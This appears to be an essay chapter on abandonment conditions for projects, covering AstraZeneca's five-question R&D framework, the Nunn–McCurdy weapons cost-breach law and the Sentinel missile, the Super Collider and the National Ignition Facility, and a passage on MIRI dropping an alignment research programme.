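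These questions are not a full abandonment condition, because they have no numerical threshold and a poor answer does not automatically end a project. A team can continue with a known weakness if it first runs the experiment most likely to expose it. This flexibility is reasonable in early research, where nearly every project has a gap, but it means the framework's strictness depends on the managers who apply it. Pangalos says the managers repeatedly turned teams down until they changed their behaviour.

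The company also changed what it rewarded. Scientists now earned credit for showing that a drug acted as intended in patients, for launches, for good research papers and for "good kills", meaning well-judged decisions to end a project. They also earned credit when a drug was accepted for Phase III, the large, expensive final trials. Pangalos did not decide which drugs were accepted, and he thought this protected against gaming because his unit could not earn credit by lowering its own standards.

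The commercial question is the most open to abuse. According to pharmaphorum, Pangalos told a pharmaceutical industry conference that he had seen companies choose the wrong dose or the wrong patients because a different use promised $2 billion in sales. *Traversing the Valley of Death for nanotechnology-based natural products* notes that AstraZeneca has warned against relying too heavily on commercial forecasts, which may be wrong by the time a drug is launched.

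### From 4% to 19%

AstraZeneca staff published two reviews of the company's record in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. Cook and colleagues (2014) covered 2005 to 2010, and Morgan and colleagues (2018) covered 2012 to 2016. Between the two periods, the share of drug candidates that completed Phase III rose from 4% to 19%, according to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018). This is the best-known result, and it is now a decade old. AstraZeneca (2021) quoted the same figures in a brochure on its research, and Endpoints News repeated them in an article on Pangalos's departure from the company.

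The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018) calls the second review an "in-house authored report". Pangalos led the review, so he was assessing a change he had championed. The end of a Phase III trial is fairly objective, which limits how much a favourable author can bias the result, but the company still chose which projects and years to count.

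No part of AstraZeneca kept the old system, so the closest comparison is the rest of the industry. Endpoints News puts the industry's average success rate at 6% in the earlier period and 4% in the later one, and PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* cites an industry average of 6% from a 2016 survey. With either figure, AstraZeneca went from below average to far above it, so a general improvement in drug research cannot explain the rise. A return to normal luck after some bad years cannot explain it either, because that would have brought the company back to only around 6%.

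The comparison is much less useful for deciding which of AstraZeneca's changes made the difference. Pascal Soriot, who became chief executive in 2012, concentrated research on cancer, on heart, kidney and metabolic disease, and on respiratory disease. Pangalos's unit shrank from about 5,000 people to 2,500 and put forward far fewer drug candidates. The share of the pipeline that matched drugs to particular groups of patients rose from 10% in 2009 to 90%, partly because of the framework but also because diagnostic tests had improved. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the figures cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, so they are weak evidence of how the framework would perform with unfamiliar biology.

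Pangalos asks his teams to imagine the market 10 to 15 years ahead, because a new drug often takes that long to develop. Many of the drugs that finished Phase III by 2016 must therefore have started before the framework existed, so the five questions could have helped managers decide which of these to continue, but not which to begin. The reviews are good evidence that AstraZeneca's research improved, but only modest evidence that the five questions caused the improvement.

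A higher success rate can also hide mistakes. If a company has 100 candidates and four succeed, its success rate is 4%. If it learns to drop 79 of the failures early, the rate rises to 19% (4 out of 21), and it has the same four medicines at a much lower cost. But if eight of the 100 would have succeeded with full support, and the company's screening keeps only four of them among the 21 it continues, the rate is still 19% even though patients have lost four useful drugs.

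AstraZeneca had written off the cancer drug olaparib before Soriot arrived, but its scientists insisted on another look after finding that it could help patients with a mutation in the BRCA genes. The company later launched the drug as Lynparza. The scientists saved it by answering the framework's fourth question, about the right patients, so companies can use the framework to rescue projects as well as end them.

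A company that celebrates stopping projects for good reasons should also check whether it has stopped some by mistake. It could follow the drugs it has sold or licensed to others, and rivals' drugs aimed at targets it has given up on. If many of those succeed, it is stopping projects too readily. The Foghorn team at X made a similar check possible by publishing its cost analysis. Anyone who finds a cheaper way to make hydrogen can use the analysis to work out whether the project deserves another try.

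## US weapons programmes: cost limits that presume cancellation

US law sets an exact cost limit for weapons programmes, whereas AstraZeneca's five questions left managers to decide how poor an answer had to be before a project ended. If the cost of each missile, ship or aircraft rises by more than a set percentage, the Secretary of Defense must terminate the programme unless the Secretary certifies to Congress that it should continue. Only Congress can amend the law, so the Pentagon can't rewrite this condition the way an AI developer can rewrite its own, yet most programmes that exceed the limit continue.

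### How the law works

Congress passed the Nunn–McCurdy law in 1982, after large cost overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile. Its main purpose was disclosure. *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (Schwartz and O'Connor, 2016), a Congressional Research Service study, quotes Representative David McCurdy's hope that the prospect of a bad public reaction would make senior officials ask whether a programme was still worth its new price. Senator John Tower compared reporting after the event to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks."

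The trigger is the cost per unit, which the law measures in two ways. One measure divides the whole cost of development, procurement and construction by the number of units. The other divides only the procurement cost. Officials compare each figure with two earlier estimates, the original baseline from the start of full development and the current baseline, which is the latest approved revision. Exceeding any one limit is enough for a breach:

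| | Rise over current baseline | Rise over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% | 30% |
| Critical breach | 25% | 50% |

The law then sets out a fixed procedure:

1. The programme manager reports unit costs every quarter, and immediately if there is good reason to suspect a breach.
2. The acquisition chief of the armed service concerned decides whether a breach has occurred. Congress must receive notice within 45 days, with the reasons for the increase and the names of the people responsible for controlling costs. After a significant breach, nothing more has to happen.
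3. After a critical breach, the Secretary investigates the cause and estimates the cost of finishing the programme as planned, finishing a modified version, or buying something else.
4. The Secretary must terminate the programme unless Congress receives a written certification within 60 days of the due date of a detailed cost report.
5. If the programme continues, the Secretary must restructure it and withdraw its most recent milestone approval, the formal permission to enter a stage such as development. It needs a new approval before it can sign new contracts, apart from any that the approving official considers necessary for the restructuring.

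Congress made termination the default in 2009 because members worried that programmes with chronic overruns kept going. The Pentagon already had to certify programmes, but the law had not explicitly required it to end those it did not certify.

The procedure is slow. In 1983, certification could come at most 97 days after the end of the quarter in which a critical breach occurred. By 2016 it could take up to 225 days, long enough for Congress to pass another budget for the programme.

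### What the Secretary must certify

The U.S. Code lists five statements, and each depends on somebody's judgement:

- **The programme is essential to national security.** The law sets no test for "essential", and nobody outside the Pentagon has to agree.
- **No alternative would provide acceptable capability at less cost.** The alternative must meet the military's stated requirement, so a demanding requirement can rule out every cheaper option.
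- **The new cost estimate is reasonable.** The Pentagon's director of cost assessment decides this. It is the most technical of the five, and later costs can prove it wrong, but an estimate can be both reasonable and far too high to be worth paying.
- **The programme has a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it.** The answer depends on which programmes the Pentagon proposes to cut.
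- **The management structure can control costs.** This is a forecast about managers whose programme has just gone badly over budget, although the Secretary may replace or reorganise them.

Under the law, officials take the military requirement as given and consider whether there is a cheaper way to meet it. None of the five criteria requires them to judge whether the weapon is worth its remaining cost, which is the comparison in the rule p × V > C.

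The law makes it almost certain that a cost breach will be detected, because the cost figures go to Congress on a schedule. It does badly on the other half of the credibility test, the penalty for continuing. A Secretary who certifies a programme has complied with the law and faces only some criticism and extra paperwork. The certification is in effect an escape clause that the Pentagon can invoke by itself.

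### How often a breach ends a programme

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has published the longest count. Its *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) found 74 breaches from 1997 to 2009, 39 of them critical, in 47 of the Pentagon's 134 major programmes. Only two of the 47, a Navy missile defence system in 2001 and the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008, ended because the Pentagon did not recertify them. Another five ended after a breach, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason. The law therefore ended between 4% and 15% of the programmes that had breaches.

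Schwartz and O'Connor cover 2007 to 2015, when there were 24 critical breaches. They name three programmes that ended afterwards, or one for every eight critical breaches: the reconnaissance helicopter, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a set of radios for ground vehicles. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, counts four terminations out of 37 breaches, but 13 of those were significant breaches, after which the law doesn't presume termination.

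The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) counts 24 breaches in the ten years from 2012, half of them critical. It does not give the number of terminations, so the figures up to 2015 remain the best guide to how often the presumption leads to termination.

These numbers are too small to show whether the 2009 amendment made termination more likely. The two cancellations that GAO tied most clearly to a breach happened before the amendment.

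### Sentinel: certified at 81% over

Sentinel is a nuclear missile that Northrop Grumman is developing to replace the Minuteman III, which entered service more than 50 years ago. The Pentagon approved its development in September 2020, at an expected cost of about $77.7 billion. On 18 January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach.

The review took almost six months. According to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review*, a "reasonably modified" programme would cost $140.9 billion, 81% more than the 2020 estimate. That figure already assumes some savings. Before the restructuring, Sentinel was heading for about $160 billion, an increase of about 106%, according to *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026). Most of the growth came from the launch sites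 and their conversion, and much less from the missile.

William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, announced on 8 July 2024 that Sentinel would continue because there was no acceptable alternative. He did not say where the extra money would come from, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review, But Cost Jumps 81%* (2024). The public therefore learned that Sentinel was a higher priority than the programmes that would lose money to it, but not which programmes those were.

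The certified estimate also became outdated quickly, because less than a year after LaPlante vouched for the programme's cost, the Air Force changed the most expensive part of it. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos, but many were too old or too expensive to upgrade, so in spring 2025 it decided to dig 450 new ones. In October 2026 it began another environmental review and disclosed that it might have to buy land for up to 120 of them, as Hadley (2026) reported in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*. The Air Force expects new silos to cost less than repairing the old ones, so the change may well be sensible.

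Sentinel's prospects in 2026 were mixed. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026), published in February, put the cost at $141 billion or more and the first flight in March 2028, about four years late. The Air Force and Northrop Grumman had still not settled the software design. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, told Defense One (2026) that the report "does not reflect where we are today." He had a point about the schedule. Stassis's *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026) reported that by September the Air Force had assembled an inert missile upright and was planning flight tests for 2027. But new cost figures were not ready that month, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*.

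Wolfe (2026) reported in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that the new development approval was near on 5 December 2026 but that the Pentagon had not yet given it. Work on Sentinel had therefore continued for almost 29 months after the certification without an approved cost baseline. The law lets the Pentagon keep a programme going while it is restructured, even after its milestone approval has been withdrawn.

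### The helicopter that the Pentagon did cancel

The Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter programme breached the "significant" cost limit in 2007 and the "critical" one in 2008. Its cost estimate had depended on Bell Helicopter building a commercial version of the same airframe, which would have let military production expand quickly, but the commercial business never materialised. Congress received notice of the critical breach in July 2008, and by October John Young, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, had cancelled the programme after consulting the Army. Pete Geren, the Secretary of the Army, said that the cost and schedule behind the original contract were "no longer valid" and that the Army had a duty to find another way to meet the need.

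Young and Geren could give up this helicopter because the Army could look for a different reconnaissance aircraft. LaPlante concluded that he had no such choice with Sentinel. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the decision depends more on whether officials think they can replace a weapon than on how far it is over budget.

People can also disagree about whether a weapon is replaceable. Because Sentinel is late, GAO expects that the Air Force may have to keep the Minuteman III in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. That would be risky because the missiles are ageing and the Air Force will need enough spare parts for two more decades of test flights. But keeping the Minuteman III was the obvious alternative to a new missile, and the Air Force may now have to rely on it for many years. The finding that no alternative was acceptable must therefore have depended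 on how much risk the Pentagon would accept and for how long.

### Resetting the baseline

The Pentagon can change the estimate to which the law's percentages apply, though not the percentages themselves. Until 2006 the limits applied only to the current baseline, which officials could revise. If a programme's unit cost rose by 24%, from 100 to 124, it stayed just under the critical limit. Once officials reset the baseline to 124, the cost could rise by another 24% to about 154. After another reset it could reach about 191, nearly double the original cost, without a critical breach.

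Congress closed most of this gap when it added the original baseline. In the example, the second increase would now cause a critical breach, because 154 is more than 50% above 100. The Pentagon's cost reports for 2005, the first to reflect the new rule, listed 17 breaches, 13 of them against the original baseline. Pentagon policy also prohibits officials from revising the current baseline to avoid a breach.

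The cost limits still have a gap, because the Pentagon may reset even the original baseline after a critical breach. Later growth in the programmes with the worst overruns is then measured from a higher figure. If Sentinel's new baseline is $141 billion and the number of missiles stays the same, its next critical breach will come at about $176 billion. That is more than twice the 2020 estimate, but the Pentagon would report it as growth of 25%.

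Some resetting makes sense because, measured against its 2020 estimate, Sentinel would be in critical breach every quarter until the programme ended, and the trigger could no longer be used to tell whether a programme had recovered or was still getting worse. Congress could keep the reset but require every later notice and certification to show the total growth since the first estimate, so that the programme's history stayed visible.

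Officials can also affect the trigger by changing how many units they buy. The Army cut its order for Excalibur artillery shells from 30,000 to 6,264 because it needed fewer. The total cost fell by 36%, but the cost per shell rose by nearly 200% because the Army spread the development cost over far fewer shells. Congress has since relaxed the rules for cases like this. A programme can keep its milestone approval if its cost per unit would have risen very little without the change in quantity, and if cost, delays or technical problems were not the reason for the change.

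That exception needs careful checking, because a smaller order can also be an excuse. The Pentagon at first blamed the critical breach of the DDG-1000 destroyer on a cut from ten ships to three. It later found that the ship also depended on ten new technologies, four of which were immature when the programme started.

### Cancellation or caution

People who think the law has failed can point to the termination rate and to repeated breaches. Of the 47 programmes in GAO's count, 18 breached more than once, and the Space Based Infrared System High satellite programme did so four times. Some of the repeat breaches reflect the stricter baseline rule of 2006, and nearly all of them came before Congress made restructuring compulsory in 2009. But restructuring doesn't always prevent another breach. The Navy's Remote Minehunting System had a critical breach in 2009 and another in 2015.

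The low termination rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The law's main measure includes sunk costs, and more than half the breaches from 2007 to 2015 occurred after production had begun, when much of the development money had been spent and cancelling would save less. Some of those programmes were probably worth finishing. Nobody has shown how many of the 24 critical breaches should have ended in termination, so one in eight could be too few or about right.

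The more favourable view is that the law forces the Pentagon to explain overruns and reconsider its plans. It has clearly forced explanations. After a critical breach, Congress receives an analysis of the cause, and these analyses have corrected the Pentagon's own account, as with the destroyer. The Army also attributed a 2009 breach in the Apache helicopter programme to its purchase of 56 newly built aircraft, but the Pentagon's cost office found that the programme would have had a critical breach without them. Sentinel gives this view some support too, since GAO considers the restructuring a chance to fix basic problems with its design and requirements. It will be clearer whether the Air Force has used that chance well when the new cost estimate appears.

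Deterrence is the hardest benefit to establish. Breaches fell from about 5.7 a year between 1997 and 2009 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. This could be because managers became more careful, but Schwartz and O'Connor list several other possible causes for the fall up to 2015, including tight budgets, better cost estimates, fewer new programmes and unusually stable leadership at the Pentagon. They found that few analysts credited the law itself.

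There is better evidence that managers try to avoid a breach, though not always by controlling costs. The manager of the Marine Corps' AH-1Z attack helicopter reportedly said that the programme had cut an order from 105 aircraft to 58 "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach." The Pentagon's Joint Staff responded more constructively with an internal "trip wire", under which it reviews some programmes once their costs are 10% over the current baseline or 25% over the original one, while there is still time to change course. Officials told GAO in 2011 that they believed this could prevent critical breaches, but that it was too early to know.

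A fall in breaches can also hide overruns that the law does not count. In 2009, GAO applied the same percentages to research and development costs alone and found nine programmes that would have had a critical breach but had never had a breach of any kind under the law. Smaller programmes and some that use a faster route to approval are outside the law.

The evidence suggests that the law works much better as a disclosure rule than as an abandonment condition. It makes the Pentagon disclose and explain large overruns, and the threat of a breach sometimes changes managers' earlier decisions. It rarely ends a programme, because the department that wants the weapon also decides whether to make an exception. Congress can still cancel a programme by refusing to fund it, whether or not its cost has crossed a limit. A stronger law would let a programme continue after a critical breach only if Congress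 voted for it, so the Pentagon would have to persuade Congress that the weapon was worth its new price.

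## Two physics projects: the Superconducting Super Collider and the National Ignition Facility

Conditions written in advance did not decide whether the Superconducting Super Collider or the National Ignition Facility (NIF) continued. Congress cancelled the collider, a particle accelerator that the Energy Department was building in Texas, in October 1993. It did so after about $2 billion of spending, although the project had no statutory cost limit of the kind that covers weapons programmes. NIF, a laser laboratory in California, missed its main goal in 2012 but kept its funding and reached the goal ten years later.

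### A price that kept rising

The collider's designers wanted to send two beams of protons around a ring 54 miles long and smash them together at 40 trillion electronvolts (TeV), more than 20 times the energy of the leading American machine. Physicists hoped above all to find the Higgs boson, a particle that would help explain why other particles have mass. The estimated cost doubled in six years:

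| Date | Estimated total cost | What the new figure reflected |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | The Energy Department's estimate for Congress |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | Detectors and early operating costs |
| January 1990 | $7.2 billion | A wider beam pipe, a stronger injector and more realistic labour costs |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | The official baseline for the revised design |
| June 1993 | More than $11 billion | Costs left out in 1991 and a three-year delay |

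Rezendes (1993) of GAO, Congress's auditor, explained the last figure to Congress in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*. The Energy Department's 1991 estimate had left out $1.2 billion for detectors, land and other items. The Clinton administration also proposed extending the work by three years, which would add at least $1.6 billion.

The delay shows a weakness in using cost as a trigger for abandonment. The government made the collider more expensive by paying for it more slowly, because each extra year brought higher prices and another year of overheads. The laboratory calculated that it could never finish if federal funding stayed at $550 million a year. Opponents who control a project's budget can therefore underfund it until its total cost looks intolerable.

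Under the rule for continuing a project, the relevant cost was the cost still to come, and the Super Collider's had grown. It rose from $5.3 billion in 1987 to about $9 billion in October 1993, when the project was one-fifth complete, according to Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993). Some of the increase was inflation, but supporters could not make the usual argument for finishing a project, that most of the money has already been spent.

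### Conditions that never became binding

In late 1989, when word of the redesign spread, Deputy Energy Secretary Henson Moore told the managers that they would build the collider for $5.9 billion "or we're not going to build it at all", according to Physics Today's *Trying Times*. This was a clear abandonment condition, but the Energy Department could drop it at any time, and by January 1991 it had adopted a baseline cost 40% higher.

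There was a respectable reason for exceeding $5.9 billion, since keeping to it might have meant building a collider that didn't work. New simulations had raised doubts about whether enough protons would survive in the narrow beam pipe for the half hour needed to fill the ring. Technical experts agreed that the design changes were essential for a reliable machine, according to a 1994 chronology by physicists advising the Department of Energy, which RootsWeb's *Super Collider* reprints.

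Congress considered firmer conditions in 1990. A House committee voted to cap federal spending at $5 billion and to make construction decisions depend on proof that a key component worked (Roanoke Times, *Panel OKs Fund Limit for Collider Project*, 1990). The White House wanted a successful test of ten magnets before anyone spent money on the tunnel (Bush, *Statement of Administration Policy*, 1990). The House passed a bill, by 309 to 109, that would also have directed the Energy Secretary to secure between 20% and 33⅓% of the cost from abroad (Voteview, *101st Congress > House > Vote 453*).

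None of these conditions seems to have bound the project. A year later, in *Federal Research* (1991), GAO was still suggesting that Congress withhold tunnel money until the magnets passed a test. GAO noted that Congress then "put no constraints" on the next budget.

The magnet condition would probably not have stopped the collider anyway. A string of five bending magnets and one focusing magnet passed its test in August 1992, and contractors began boring the main tunnel in January 1993. The advisers' chronology records no technical problems serious enough to stop the project at the time it ended.

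The project would have failed to meet the financial conditions much sooner. The federal share of the 1991 baseline was $5.6 billion, already above the committee's cap. The department was seeking $1.7 billion from foreign governments and had received about $15 million by December 1992, less than 0.2% of the total cost. If Congress had made the cap binding, it would have had to reconsider the project before most of the $2 billion had been spent. Instead, contractors dug nearly 15 miles of main tunnel after the House first voted to end the project.

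Strict conditions can also be expensive. One proposed amendment would have barred all construction until the Energy Secretary certified that industry could mass-produce the magnets. The committee's chairman warned that this could delay the project by 18 months and cost up to $2 billion, as much as Congress eventually lost by stopping the project late.

### Why Congress stopped

In 1989 the House voted 331 to 92 to proceed with construction. In 1992 it voted 232 to 181 to end the project, but the Senate backed the collider by 62 to 32 and prevailed in negotiations between the chambers. The House voted to end it again in June 1993, by 280 to 150 (AIP, *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider*, 1993). On 30 September the Senate voted 57 to 42 to keep it (AIP, *Back from the Precipice*, 1993). On 19 October the House voted 282 to 143 to instruct its negotiators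 to end the project (AIP, *Back to the Precipice*, 1993), and this time the Senate gave way. The $640 million meant for another year's work went towards closing the site.

GAO had expected otherwise. Its *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) warned that continued funding would become more likely as the investment grew, even if costs rose and other countries did not pay. One possible explanation is that many of the members who voted in 1993 had not made the original decision. *Looking Back* (1993), an early assessment by the American Institute of Physics, notes that 81 of the 113 first-term members who voted opposed the collider. But even without them, the House would have voted against it by about 200 to fewer than 120.

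Cost and the budget deficit, the critics' main arguments, cannot fully explain why the collider was cancelled. The space station had similar problems, but it survived by a single vote in June 1993, the same week the House voted against the collider, according to AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993). The station supported more jobs in more places, and the United States had already signed agreements with foreign partners. CERN, the European physics laboratory, later finished its Large Hadron Collider with financial backing from more than 20 countries, even though the estimated cost rose by more than half between 1996 and 2009.

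The American collider lacked such backing partly because the government had designed it as a national project. *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015) repeats former CERN head Herwig Schopper's account of talks in Washington. European and Japanese representatives asked whether they could still discuss the design, and the leader of the American delegation replied, "you join or leave it". Japan also hesitated because it doubted that Congress would keep funding the project, while members of Congress complained that Japan had not contributed. If the government had made foreign money a binding requirement before choosing the design and the site, it might have broken this deadlock.

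Poor management made the problem worse and harder to see. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) found that the contractor still had no fully working system for tracking costs. The contractor's accounts showed a net saving of $2.1 million, but would have shown a deficit of $19.9 million if staff had recorded known increases promptly. The department also planned to stay within the baseline by cutting or postponing components, including parts of the detectors. A project can meet a cost limit this way while becoming less useful, so the limit needs to be paired with a minimum for what the project must deliver.

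Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, emphasised the end of the Cold War, which weakened the case for spending on national prestige. He later found direct evidence that the end of the Cold War had also changed diplomatic priorities. In March 1993, White House staff advised President Clinton not to ask Japan's prime minister for $1 billion, because the request might suggest that the collider mattered more than Japanese aid to Russia. Riordan (2016) concluded that the project was too large for one country to pursue. This is the most convincing explanation, because the project's size contributed to both the management problems and the need for foreign money.

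Riordan also thinks that a collider with half the energy would likely have survived and found the Higgs boson. He recognises that this judgement depends on hindsight. CERN found the particle in 2012 with its machine running at about half its design energy. If the Higgs had been much heavier, the Texan collider might have been the only one able to find it, and many people would now call the cancellation a blunder, even though Congress would have made the same decision on the same information.

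### The deadline at the National Ignition Facility

NIF fires 192 laser beams at a target containing a small capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The capsule implodes, and its centre becomes hot and dense enough for the nuclei to fuse and release energy. If this energy heats the surrounding fuel fast enough, the reaction spreads through it. The working definition of ignition used by a National Academies panel is a gain greater than one, meaning fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the target. This gain excludes the much larger amount of electricity needed to run the lasers.

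The National Ignition Campaign aimed to achieve ignition by 30 September 2012. The forum post *NIF has not yet achieved ignition* (2012) quotes the instruction Congress had given in case it failed. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US nuclear weapons programme and pays for NIF, would have to submit a report by 30 November explaining the barriers to ignition, the steps it would take on a revised schedule, and the effect on its weapons work. The condition had a measurable trigger and a firm date, but it only required the NNSA to write a report.

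The campaign's yield fell short of its goal by a factor of more than 50. *NIF achieves record double fusion yield* (2018) reports that a shot that year released 54 kilojoules, double the previous record. No shot in 2012 can therefore have released more than about 27 kilojoules, while the lasers deliver nearly 2,000.

The researchers had also misjudged the physics. Their models indicated that they could keep unwanted material from mixing into the hot centre of the fuel and cooling it, but experiments showed far more mixing than expected, according to Nuclear News' *What's next for the inertial confinement fusion effort?* (2013). The capsule design relied on those models, so the error was a reason to trust the next forecast less.

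In its December report, NNSA wrote that it was too early to tell whether NIF could achieve ignition. The agency replaced the rush to a deadline with a three-year plan to understand the physics, gave more of NIF's time to weapons experiments and basic science, and put more emphasis on two other machines that use different approaches to fusion. Riccardo Betti, a physicist at the University of Rochester, thought the slower pace was common sense, but warned that giving less time to ignition would make success less likely.

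According to NNSA slides, a committee with one leading member from each of six organisations in the research programme drew up and agreed on the plan, then delivered it to the agency. Congress had wanted the agency's best judgement on whether ignition was possible, but the careers and laboratories of the people who supplied the plan depended on the programme continuing.

Outside experts were also reluctant to treat the missed deadline as decisive. A committee of the National Academies wrote in 2013 that the miss did not lessen the long-term technical prospects for energy from this kind of fusion. That view is defensible for the whole field, which has several possible ways of compressing the fuel, but harder to defend for NIF itself. A well-funded attempt that falls so far short should make anyone think the same machine is less likely to succeed soon.

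### Why NIF could continue

NIF had a second purpose. Scientists use its experiments to study how nuclear weapons behave without exploding one, and this work has value even if the fuel never ignites. If W is the value of that work, the rule for going on becomes

p × V + W > C

If finishing a project would cost another 30 and success would be worth 100, the project needs a 30% chance of success to break even. If it would also produce weapons research worth 25 whether or not it succeeded, the required chance would fall to 5%.

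A second purpose can be a sound reason to continue, but it also makes failure harder to establish, because managers can point to whichever goal is going better. Officials told GAO for its 2010 review, *Nuclear Weapons*, that missing ignition in 2012 would not immediately affect the weapons programme, but that the consequences would grow more serious over time. That answer made the deadline less important and gave NNSA a reason to keep trying after missing it.

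The government had also finished building NIF, so it faced mainly the cost of running it, while the collider still needed most of its construction money. This justifies treating the two projects differently, even if money already spent is ignored.

NNSA had earlier made the construction project easier to complete by removing work from it. GAO found that the agency had moved tasks needed for the first ignition attempt, such as building concrete doors to protect staff from radiation, into the ignition campaign. The agency also added major new work to the campaign in 2008. These changes left more to do before the 2012 deadline, and GAO warned that delays in the deferred tasks could push ignition beyond it.

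### Ignition, ten years late

In 2018, six years after the deadline, the record yield was still about 3% of the laser energy. A shot in August 2021 produced more than 1.3 megajoules, 25 times the 2018 record, according to Nuclear News' *National Ignition Facility experiment achieves record-breaking yield* (2021). In December 2022 NIF achieved ignition, producing about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of roughly 1.5.

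Yields from later shots rose to 3.88 megajoules in July 2023, according to TechSpot's *Fusion breakthrough*, and 5.2 megajoules in February 2024. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) reports that on 7 April 2025 NIF produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 4.13.

That shot was still the record in February 2026, when NIF's director, Brunton (2026), reported to the facility's users in *National Ignition Facility Update*. By then damage to the optics had forced NIF to limit its lasers to 1.9 megajoules, which he blamed on late funding for repairs. In April, NNSA (2026) approved an upgrade, citing the needs of the weapons stockpile. Brunton expects the upgraded lasers to start work in 2032 and to produce more than 30 megajoules.

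### Judging the decision without the outcome

A strict abandonment rule applied in 2012 would have ended the National Ignition Facility's pursuit of ignition, which later succeeded. Even a rule that gave the researchers six more years to get close to the target would have ended it. Ignition is self-reinforcing, so the yield stays low until conditions in the fuel are nearly right and then rises very fast. Anyone using yield to decide whether to abandon the effort would therefore have seen little encouraging evidence until shortly before it succeeded.

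A better trigger would have tracked the conditions that make ignition possible. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) plots one such measure, the Lawson parameter, which combines the density of the fuel with how long it holds together. NNSA could have promised to end the ignition work if this measure did not improve for, say, three years. Such a rule would have distinguished slow progress from none, though it might still have ended the work at NIF during a temporary stall.

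But the success does not show that continuing was a good bet. Suppose 20 projects have each missed a major deadline, and each needs another $30 million to finish and would be worth $100 million if it succeeded. If all 20 continue and four succeed, their backers spend $600 million to gain $400 million. Continuing them all was a mistake, even though each of the four successful teams can truthfully say that a strict rule would have ended a project that went on to succeed.

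The 2022 shot is some evidence of how likely ignition was. Someone who in 2012 considered a 10% and a 50% chance of eventual ignition equally plausible should now favour the 50% estimate by five to one. But this reasoning is misleading about missed deadlines in general if people mostly cite projects that eventually succeeded. To learn whether organisations should continue after missing a deadline, a researcher would need a list of projects drawn up before anyone knew how they ended. Even that list would leave gaps, because nobody can observe what a cancelled project would have achieved.

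Continuing at NIF in 2012 was probably reasonable, and would have been even if ignition had never been achieved. The machine already existed, the government valued its weapons experiments, and the new plan covered three years rather than an indefinite period. The researchers' confidence was a much weaker reason, since their models had just failed. Congress required a revised schedule, but it should also have asked NNSA to state what result at the end of that schedule would persuade it to give up.

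Congress also had a good case for stopping the collider. The project still needed about $9 billion, its cost controls were unreliable, and the expected foreign partners had not joined. CERN's later discovery of the Higgs boson made the cancellation less damaging to physics, but the discovery should not count in favour of the decision, because nobody voting in 1993 could have known that a smaller machine would be enough.

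## Alignment research programmes that were dropped or redirected

Researchers or their managers usually decide when to give up a line of work in AI alignment, the field that aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), OpenAI and Google DeepMind each dropped or cut back a major alignment programme between 2020 and 2025, and none appears to have said publicly beforehand what result would make it stop. MIRI and DeepMind changed course mainly because of what their researchers had learned. OpenAI broke up a team that, according to its members, never received most of the computing power the company had promised.

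### MIRI's search for new foundations

MIRI is a small American non-profit with a history of changing direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

In 2017 MIRI began a new research programme alongside its older mathematical work. AI developers normally train models by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. The resulting models are very hard to understand. *2018 Update* (2018) describes the new programme as a bet that researchers could find another way to build capable systems that would be transparent from the start. Staff wrote software to test their ideas. They measured success by "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without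 accidentally talking nonsense, and did not try to match ordinary machine learning for speed or convenience.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that nobody there expected the research "to die soon". He and his colleagues had ideas about which short-term achievements would indicate progress, but his update did not list them. MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private, because it feared that some insights might help others build more powerful AI and because its researchers found that they thought more freely when they did not expect to publish. MIRI accepted that this would make the work harder for donors to judge, but it also meant that only insiders could tell whether the programme was failing.

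MIRI had been more open about its older work. Its *2018 in Review* (2019) records that Scott Garrabrant, who led that research, predicted how much progress each part would make in a year and later graded the results. Such predictions could have served as a trigger for abandoning work if MIRI had also said what it would do when progress fell short.

In December 2019 MIRI reported that it was making steady progress on the new programme but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He couldn't tell whether they had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

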